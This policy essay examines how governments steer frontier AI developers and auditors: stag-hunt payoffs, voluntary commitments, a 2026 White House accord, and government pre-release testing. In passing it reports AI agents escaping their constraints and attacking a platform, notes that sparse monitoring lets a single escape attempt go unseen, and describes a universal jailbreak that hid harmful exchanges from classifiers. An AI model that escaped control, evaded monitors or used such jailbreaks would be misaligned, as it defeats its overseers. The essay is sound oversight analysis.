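# How governments and other bodies steer private AI developers and outside auditors toward shared safety goals

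## Who is being steered, and what makes steering work

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers largely decide how much safety work to do before releasing a model and which outsiders may examine it. Governments that want a say in those decisions have mostly had to act without the usual regulatory tools, so they negotiate, buy, fund and sue. Some private organisations with enough money or standing to have influence do the same.

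Outside evaluators test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Third-party auditors check a developer's safety claims or controls against stated criteria, such as whether the company restricts access to a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) as promised. One organisation may do both, but only an audit needs a standard to be useful. Funders, meaning public agencies and philanthropies, pay for safety research or for the evaluators themselves. Large buyers, such as government departments and big firms, can write safety conditions into their contracts.

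Frontier AI developers and their auditors in the United States work outside a formal regulatory system. A developer needs no licence to train a model, has no dedicated supervisor and usually has no legal duty to let an auditor in, whereas a bank must hold a licence, answer to a supervisor that can inspect it and submit to audits. Most of the auditors hold no licence either. General law still applies, so a customer can sue over a broken contract and a state can sue over a deceptive promise. This description fits the European Union less well because it has a general AI statute, and some US states have begun to legislate.

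Executive Order 14110 required companies that trained large models to share safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development, but the Trump administration rescinded it. A replacement on the scale of a licensing system looks distant. LawAI's legal analysis, *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, says that comprehensive oversight of how companies create and release frontier models would probably need substantial new legislation. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report that comprehensive federal measures are seen as unlikely within five to ten years, and they advise decision-makers to consider what can go ahead without the federal government.

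### Why a goal has to come before a check

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to keep or cut an expensive safety programme. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is Alder's.

| | Birch keeps | Birch cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder cuts** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

When Alder and Birch both keep their safety programmes, customers trust their products and each developer gets a payoff of 4. A developer that cuts its programme alone ships earlier but carries more risk of an accident, for a payoff of 3. Its rival pays for the safety work, loses the market and gets 0. If both cut, each gets 2. Let *q* be Alder's estimate of the chance that Birch will keep its programme. Keeping is then worth 4*q* to Alder, and cutting is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so Alder does better by keeping only if *q* exceeds two-thirds. If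 each developer thinks the other is equally likely to keep or cut, both cut and get 2, although both would prefer 4.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, and in such a game information alone can change the result. Suppose Birch passes an inspection by an auditor who is right 80% of the time, whether the correct verdict is pass or fail. Alder's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which is above the threshold, so Alder keeps its programme without any threat of a fine. Information alone would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma. If the reward for cutting alone rose from 3 to 5, each developer would do better by cutting whatever the other did, and only a change in the payoffs would help.

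The auditor's pass has this effect only if it covers the safety work Alder has in mind. If Alder means tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but the auditor checked whether Birch's staff can copy the weights, Alder may learn nothing relevant, in which case its estimate stays at 0.5 and it cuts.

The same trouble arises inside a single company. One auditor tests whether Birch's model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of requests for dangerous biological help, finds that it refuses 97 per cent, and reports success. Another checks whether Birch followed its written release procedure, finds the records in order, and also reports success. But suppose Birch altered the model after the biology test, and its procedure allows a release without repeating the test. Both reports are accurate, yet nobody knows how the model on sale behaves. The claim that a company "passed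 an independent audit" therefore means almost nothing unless the criteria are given with it.

Writing those criteria is hard, and people who agree on that draw opposite conclusions from it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* that people can so far state their goals for AI governance only in the vaguest terms. He concludes that private bodies, which can experiment and revise, should discover the rules before governments fix them in law. He wrote the essay on joining Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private governance of AI. Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025), in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, draw on 49 interviews and an analysis of 150 bills in Congress to propose that the government define a policy goal first. Industry, government and civil society would then write the evaluation standards together, independent auditors would certify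 against them, and courts and agencies would settle who pays for harm. They acknowledged in March 2025 that the audit market their plan relies on did not exist, and they wanted standards for the auditors as well, to avoid what they call "audit and process theater". Ball has a point about premature rules, but private auditors still need a criterion, and a body that competes for clients has some reason to choose an easy one.

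### Direct or indirect, hard or soft

The political science chapter *Orchestration* (2015), by Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl, distinguishes four modes of governance by whether a governor deals with its target directly or through an intermediary, and whether it has hard control or only soft influence. The table lists the four terms with AI examples.

| | Hard | Soft |
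|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | *Hierarchy*: an agency enforces a statute against developers | *Collaboration*: a government and developers agree on voluntary promises |
| **Indirect** | *Delegation*: a state appoints auditors and can dismiss them | *Orchestration*: a government funds or endorses an evaluator that already wants to test models |

Only delegation and orchestration work through others, and *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) sets out how they differ. In delegation, a principal grants authority to an agent on conditions and can take it back. The principal can therefore choose the agent for competence, and its main worry is that the agent will slack off. Many towns that handed their water supply to private firms found that the firms persistently neglected maintenance despite their contracts. In orchestration, the intermediary joins voluntarily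 because it already shares the goal. The orchestrator can offer money, practical help, guidance and public endorsement, all with conditions attached, but it cannot give orders. It has to choose intermediaries for their motives and may have to accept weak ability. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation found willing partners in multi-ethnic local groups, but these groups had little influence over anyone because they refused to take sides.

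Delegation can also turn into orchestration without any change in the formal terms. Governments seldom cancel a weapons contract that runs late and over budget, because changing supplier is costly and embarrassing, so the power to dismiss a contractor gives them little control. A government with only a handful of competent evaluators to choose from would be in much the same position. It also might not want tight control. States accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency only if no single state appears to run them, and developers could similarly become unwilling to admit an evaluator that appeared to be controlled by one government.

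Orchestration tends to fail when the job requires an intermediary to risk heavy losses. Abbott and his co-authors give the example of mercenary captains in Renaissance Italy, whose employers could not force them into battles that threatened their livelihood. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access faces a milder version of this risk whenever it publishes an unwelcome result. Supporting intermediaries can also backfire. European governments helped their national banks grow, and many of those banks, once large and international, lobbied to move oversight to the European level.

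Abbott and colleagues accept that orchestration can become whitewashing, a show of governance with nothing behind it. They argue that even weak orchestration may be the best mode available where delegation is not viable, because it should then be compared with no governance. That seems too generous to audits, since a false pass can be worse than no audit. If Alder believes a false pass and keeps its safety programme while Birch cuts, Alder ends with 0. With no audit, Alder would have cut as well and ended with 2. Having been misled once, it is also unlikely to trust the next certificate.

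*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) offers a broader model, covering both hard and soft arrangements, in which regulation is a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target. In frontier AI, the developer is the target and the auditor is the intermediary. The regulator can be a government, a private standards body or, by extension, a buyer that sets conditions. Intermediaries bring expertise, independence, legitimacy and the capacity to work on the ground, but an intermediary may have some of these and lack others. An auditor may be independent on paper yet rely on the target for its income. Private auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before it burned in 2012. The companion article *Enriching the RIT framework*, also by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, emphasizes how intermediaries get their position and who selects them, which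 in AI is often the developer.

### When a company keeps a costly practice

A shared goal and a capable auditor still leave the company free to decide that a safety practice costs too much. A simple inequality captures most of that decision. Let *C* be the cost of the practice and *B* the benefit that comes with compliance, such as contracts, funds or legal protection. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a breach, and *S* the sanction that follows. A company that keeps the practice ends with *B* − *C*. A company that drops it expects to lose *pS*. Keeping is the better choice when

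*C* < *B* + *pS*.

If the practice costs the company $50 million (*C*), keeping it brings a benefit of $10 million (*B*), and the sanction for dropping it is $100 million (*S*), the company keeps the practice when 50 < 10 + 100*p*. The probability of detection, *p*, must therefore exceed 0.4. If the benefit rises to $30 million, *p* only has to exceed 0.2. If the benefit stays at $10 million but the sanction is $40 million or less, no auditor can change the company's decision, because even certain detection costs it no more than the $40 million it saves by dropping the practice.

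Detection here covers the whole process from inspection to published finding. An auditor that discovers 80 per cent of breaches and reports half of them therefore has a *p* of 0.4, which is just too low. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that auditors do shade their reports when the firm they audit hires and pays them.

The inequality also assumes that only companies that comply receive the benefit *B*, but many buyers will pay any supplier that *claims* to comply until somebody proves otherwise. The condition then becomes *C* < *p*(*B* + *S*), and with the original numbers *p* must exceed 50/110, about 0.45. Even a generous contract therefore has to be backed by checking.

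Legal protection is the most debated form of *B*. A 2025 draft of the Californian bill SB 813 offered developers a shield against tort claims (civil suits for harm) if they met the standards of a private body licensed by the state's Attorney General. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, points out in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that the shield attracts developers only to the extent that they fear unpredictable liability. Making liability law clearer and fairer would make the shield less attractive, which gives the scheme's supporters a reason to leave the law as it is.

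Leicht's other objection is to the inequality itself. Some developers say they believe that a sufficiently powerful model will be a turning point in human history, and a company that believes this may consider a long lawsuit unimportant. Because delay is part of the cost of safety work, this belief could be represented as a very large *C*, but then no realistic fine would be large enough. Leicht takes these developers at their word, though it is uncertain how many would act this way. Conviction can also lead the people who run a company to do the safety work even at a loss.

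Reputation is also hard to fit into the sum. It can add to *B* or to *S*, but it depends on journalists, employees and customers, whom no government directs. *C* also depends on what rivals do. In the game between Alder and Birch, keeping the programme leaves Alder 1 better off if Birch keeps its own and 2 worse off if Birch cuts. A promise by the whole industry might therefore lower *C* for each member, if the members believe one another.

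### RAND's three roles for business and civil society

Private actors control much of what changes *B*. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a June report from the US research organisation RAND, describes three roles that companies and civil society can play where governments are too slow to act alone.

One role is to manage technical and operational risk where it originates. Frontier developers, cloud providers and organisations that put AI to high-risk uses could maintain separate risk functions, set formal routes for escalating concerns and document safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Smaller users could start with a named responsible executive, an inventory of their AI uses roughly sorted by risk, and a way for a human to override consequential decisions. Another role is to shape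 incentives. Large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia could write safety criteria into procurement, due diligence and assurance. The last role is social, and employers, unions, philanthropies and community organisations could fill it by planning for displaced workers, strengthening local resilience and communicating credibly about risks and benefits.

In the inequality, the practices that make up the risk-management role have a cost *C*, the incentive role raises *B* and perhaps *p*, and the social role does not appear. None of the three roles carries a legal penalty, so a developer that ignores every recommendation at most loses business.

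Cibralic and colleagues drew on a targeted literature review, semi-structured interviews with practitioners, and observations from five tabletop exercises that RAND designed. These methods are well suited to finding ideas. Girven reports that RAND's wider series of exercises on artificial general intelligence included 52 two-hour sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a format in which players work through a crisis scenario with a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor. The outcome depends on the scenario and on who takes part, and no player loses a contract or a product launch by choosing caution. Interviews have a similar weakness, since practitioners can say what they think is feasible without facing the consequences of doing it. The RAND team's judgement that its proposals are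 feasible under existing conditions is therefore informed opinion, and it doesn't establish whether any developer would change course.

A critic at the Institute for Sustainable Development thinks that many would not. ISDUS's *Beyond Regulation*, a response to what appears to be the same report, argues that RAND relies too heavily on voluntary corporate governance and on the firms that use AI, and compares this to handing car buyers a blueprint for their own seatbelts. The comparison ignores RAND's proposals for developers and large purchasers, but the complaint about self-interest is fair, because a purchaser's safety criteria matter only if the purchaser will reject a model it wants. The critic would rather make the producers of foundational models liable for the models' flaws, and have chip designers, cloud companies and leading developers deny computing power to anyone who refuses common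 standards. That would give a private coalition something close to licensing power, and the essay gives no example of a chip designer or cloud company willing to use it.

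## The 2026 White House accord and the pledges before it

A government that cannot order a safety measure can still ask companies to promise it publicly. The Biden White House got AI companies to make such promises in 2023, and governments meeting in Seoul secured more in 2024. In September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects, but enough time has passed to check whether companies kept their 2023 promises.

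### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traced that record for every company that signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard the weights of unreleased models, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. The companies said they would keep to these terms until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI.

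The White House widened the scope of the commitments between the July and September signings. The July commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had no commitments to meet for the models it released. The September commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one, which brought in companies some way behind the leaders.

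In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them were already on the 2023 White House list. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China, so the commitments covered some developers that a US president could hardly have brought together. The eight commitments aim to improve risk management, increase accountability and give outsiders enough transparency. They centre on a framework that each company writes for handling risks from its frontier models, so the companies largely set the rules they promise to follow. Wang and colleagues describe the Seoul commitments but score only the White House ones.

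### How the companies scored

The White House text contained no test of whether a company had kept its commitments, so Wang and colleagues made one by dividing the text into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt that a scorer could mark yes or no. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff whose jobs require it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a modest rate, since two people choosing yes or no by coin toss would agree on about half. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague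 wording of the commitments.

The average company scored 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3 per cent) and Apple came last with four (13.3 per cent). The averages for the eight commitments vary about as widely.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
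| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% or 17% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about weight protection, the lowest-scoring item on either figure. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, and the introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The results section gives 22.9 per cent, and the table of scores gives Palantir the full three points, which accounts for the whole difference.

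The overall average slightly overstates how well the companies did, because half of the 16 make no audio or image models and received the points for labelling such content by default. Without the four labelling indicators, the average falls to about 47 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of companies that build the most capable models, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten. Some of that gap is probably because certain promises barely apply to some companies. A promise to protect model weights, for example, means little for a business that mostly uses other companies' models.

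Public disclosure is only a proxy for conduct, so scores based on it can be too low or too high. Only one of the eight commitments obliged the companies to publish anything, so a zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and the company may still have done the work in private. A security team, for example, has good reason not to disclose how it protects weights. Other scores may be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for taking part in a forum on safety practices just for belonging to a consortium that a federal agency had set up.

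The scores also don't distinguish promises that changed companies' behaviour from promises to carry on as before. Every company publicly describes its models' capabilities, for example, but it would do that anyway to sell them. Sharing information with government is more likely to be new behaviour. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Wang and colleagues do show, more narrowly, that 17 months after the first companies signed, an outsider could not confirm nearly half of what the signatories had promised.

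The paper draws three recommendations from this. Commitments should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it was met, fit the signatory's place in the industry, and be open to public checking. For instance, each company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did and says whether it would have done the same without the promise.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

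A company can also make a precise promise on its own and then find it too burdensome to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for matching safeguards to the abilities of its models, once included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

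In the game between Alder and Birch, an unconditional pledge to pause commits Alder to keeping its safety programme whatever Birch does. If Birch cuts its own programme, Alder gets 0 and Birch gets 3. The revised policy removes the worst case for a developer that pauses. If a pause lasted four months, a developer with a six-month lead would still be two months ahead at the end, but a developer with a one-month lead would be three months behind a less cautious company.

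That is a reasonable defence of the change, but the new promise is much harder to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has paused, but whether its lead is "significant" depends on rivals' unreleased models. Even Anthropic can only guess at those, and it makes the judgement itself. A less generous reading is that Anthropic kept the pledge only until doing so might cost it money. We can't tell from one case which reading is right, since a company worried about safety and a company worried about revenue would both have wanted the same revision.

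Anthropic's later behaviour fits the more charitable reading a little better. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading firms to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted safety measures to have time to catch up, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. A company in an assurance game would want this, because it prefers restraint as long as the others show it too. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals to slow down while it carried on, so the call is weak evidence until somebody can observe what the companies do.

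### The four layers of the accord

The politics of AI shifted after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints, beginning with an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. On 28 September, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that had failed its internal safety tests. The next day, Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House, which led to the accord.

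Six executives signed alongside Trump. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had also signed in 2023, and both scored above average, but neither signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the lunch.

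The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The innermost layer is internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as the developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The controls apply during training as well as after release, which matters because a model with access to tools can do damage before it is released. The accord calls for these controls to be "robust" but does not specify a standard, so a company that reviews a tiny sample of its agents' actions and one that reviews all of them could both claim to comply.

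The next layer is an internal team, which the company is to "empower" to ensure that the controls work and any problems get fixed. The companies used the same word in 2023, when they promised to empower their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave a point for that promise only if a company named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection, out of 16 companies, earned it. The accord doesn't specify whether the new team may delay a release, or whether it answers to the executives whose product it is checking.

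Under the accord, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Most of the signatories had used external testers before, and Wang and colleagues had already found public evidence of external red-teaming at all five accord companies in their study. But red-teamers attack a model, while the accord calls for an audit of the company's controls.

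Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring system to read one in a hundred of an agent's actions and to alert staff if any of those is an attempt to enter an outside network. If the auditor confirms that the system does this, the system passes, yet an agent that makes a single attempt has a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice. To catch this, the auditor would have to assess whether the control is good enough for the danger, and the accord doesn't clearly assign auditors that task.

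Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors is to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is potentially the strongest of the four layers because directors can overrule a chief executive, but much depends on whether they can do so without risking their seats. The accord doesn't define "independent", and a director whom a founder can remove at will is barely so.

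Listed companies use much the same structure for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But in accounting, someone other than the client writes the rules that the auditor applies, and in the United States a separate body inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord provides for neither. The signatories promised to meet to "establish standards and best practices", which leaves the companies being audited to write the criteria. Carvão and colleagues, by contrast, wanted government and civil society to take part.

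The four layers provide for reports to the board but don't mention publication. This weakens the accord as a way for rivals to reassure one another, because Alder learns nothing from an audit report that only Birch's directors read. The 2023 commitments were better in this one respect, since the companies promised public reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests. A confidential report is still useful, because directors who have received a written warning find it harder to claim ignorance later, and a court may order the company to hand the warning over.

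### What force the accord has

The document has no legal force, though Trump told reporters it was "morally binding", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Eastland also notes that the document suggests companies "should" implement the four layers, but near the end the signatories declare that each of their companies is "committed to doing this". This inconsistency could lead to disputes over whether a company that fell short had broken a commitment.

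Trump called the arrangement "self-regulation" and added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI". Those agencies can act after a crime, but they don't inspect an AI company's controls or decide whether its auditor is competent. A state can also go to court over a broken safety promise, as California has done with OpenAI.

Companies have more reason to keep a voluntary promise if they expect Congress to impose something harsher when they fail. The signatories acknowledged that possibility, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the threat was weak on the day they signed.

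That same Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had introduced the bill with two fellow Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, in a push for stronger federal oversight (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). He had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so the defeat doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

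Senate talks between the parties on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the White House that day, promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He had argued the day before that heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said the lunch would be a failure unless those present started talking about "real guardrails".

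The companies had more to fear in the longer term. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter rules for AI. Trump had earlier dismissed doomsday fears about AI as "a hoax", so his signature under a call for outside audits is some evidence that voter pressure influenced him. It may have influenced the executives too, but a company only has to sign to calm voters, and the harder work of keeping its commitments comes later.

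### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls them "official deadlines for four central goals" of a "nonbinding accord". CNA (2026) gives a fuller account and quotes the White House statement. The strength of the commitment varies by item.

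| What each company is to do | Deadline | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | agreed |
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | agreed |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

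The phrases in quotation marks are the White House's own, and "agreed" is CNA's summary. No court will enforce any of these commitments, but their wording affects what others can fairly accuse a company of. A developer with no auditor on 1 January would have broken an agreement, while one whose board committee had not met by 1 February would only have missed an aim. The softest wording therefore applies to the committee that is supposed to make sure the problems everyone else finds are fixed.

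Each company must also hire its auditor a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. During that month the auditor can study the systems and records, but it may have no agreed level to measure them against. If the standards are ready only on the last permitted day, a committee of directors that meets by that day can review whether the company has built the four layers, but not how the controls have performed against the standards. Because the standards are "internal", each company might write its own, in which case a pass would mean something different at each of the six companies.

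The auditor's task had meanwhile become vaguer. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked, but in the December statement it is to "monitor model safety". An organisation that only tests finished models could plausibly claim to do that. Companies could therefore name an evaluator they already work with, which would be the quickest way to meet the 28-day deadline for hiring an auditor. Before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, had already promised to use independent evaluators. A named auditor on 31 December would be poor evidence that the accord had changed anything at those companies, though it would be better evidence at a signatory that had never made such a promise.

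### Who may call themselves an auditor

Auditors were among the accord's critics. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026), who heads the assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the accord but objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She describes a developer that hires a firm, agrees a narrow scope with it and receives a favourable report. The firm's objectivity would be doubtful if it had helped to design the controls, and customers might take the report as a verdict on the whole system even if the scope left out the main risks.

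She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before work begins, use transparent methods and have the quality of their work checked independently. She also concedes that no single profession is ready to assess every part of an AI system. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine governance and evidence. Her example of progress is a joint offering from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

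In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argued that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from being undercut. Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million, a superficial one costs $300,000, and either satisfies the accord. A developer that wants only to comply will buy the cheap one, and after a few years the thorough firms will have cut their standards or left the market.

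Both critics would profit from the rules they recommend. Schellman sells accredited assurance, as the Fortune article discloses, and an accreditation requirement would bring it clients. The requirement could also shut out small technical evaluators, who may understand frontier models better than any established audit firm but have never sought accreditation. That is a reason to be wary of requiring accreditation, but the underlying criticism is correct, because the external layer does not define an auditor. Under California's SB 813, by contrast, the state designates the assessors.

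The signatories' case for the accord is that so many of them accepted it. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and to several layers of audits. He and Huang had played down fears of runaway AI, while Amodei and Musk had called for caution, yet all four signed. The administration was also divided. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters, she says, generally want slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who was at the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If the text had specified an auditor's qualifications, this group would have had to agree on which organisations met them. Leaving the auditor undefined was probably one of the concessions needed to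 get everyone to sign.

The concession may have been worth making, since Anthropic's experience with its pause pledge suggests how hard it can be for one company to keep a promise alone. But a joint promise helps only if the signatories believe one another, and they have little reason to when an auditor is unnamed and the scope of its audit is unknown. The companies could fix much of this without a licensing system or a new accord if each published the name of its auditor, any commercial ties between them, the criteria the auditor applied and the parts of the system it did not examine. These disclosures would not reveal how a company protects its model weights, and they would let a rival or a customer tell a $3 million audit from a $300,000 one.

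## Voluntary government testing before release

The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Governments can also offer to examine models themselves, as the US and UK already do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also funds research. Neither body licenses models, so a developer gives them access only if it expects to benefit.

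### What each side gets

Few organisations can tell a company whether its model could help a hostile state. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Microsoft's Natasha Crampton gave a similar reason for working with CAISI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably draw on intelligence they could not publish. Developers also gain credibility, because customers may trust a government's verdict on a model more than the developer's own.

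In return, the government learns what a model can do before the public can use it. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because if a model refuses every request for help with hacking, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

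NIST did not announce that CAISI had the right to publish its findings or the power to hold back a model's release. In practice, the White House has decided whether CAISI can publish. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says CAISI was still not publishing its research five months later.

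Anthropic calls its work with both institutes voluntary, so AISI also has to rely on persuasion if it wants Anthropic to delay a release. The company does not disclose who controls what either institute may publish about its models.

### A safeguard that Anthropic rebuilt

Anthropic's account includes a clear case of government testing that changed a product. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. These classifiers are automated filters designed to detect attempts to get harmful material out of a model.

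The testers had much more access than a customer has. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. It also gave them design documents, a list of known weaknesses and live access to the classifiers' scores, which showed how close a failed attempt had come to working. At critical stages the two sides were in touch daily.

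Among other flaws, the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that technique.

This is good evidence that an invited tester can find serious flaws and that a developer will fix them, but it comes from the developer. Anthropic gives no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after the change, and it doesn't mention postponing a release. Companies are unlikely to publicize findings they ignored, so published cases will tend to be successes. NIST says its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", but does not say in its announcement how many of the 40 evaluations led to one.

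### The order of 2 June 2026

The executive order that led to CAISI's silence also created a second, more secretive route for testing. Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. According to PBS News, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the final order gives it up to 30, according to Gizmodo. It is unclear whether Trump's objection was to the longer window.

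The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models meet the threshold. In the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

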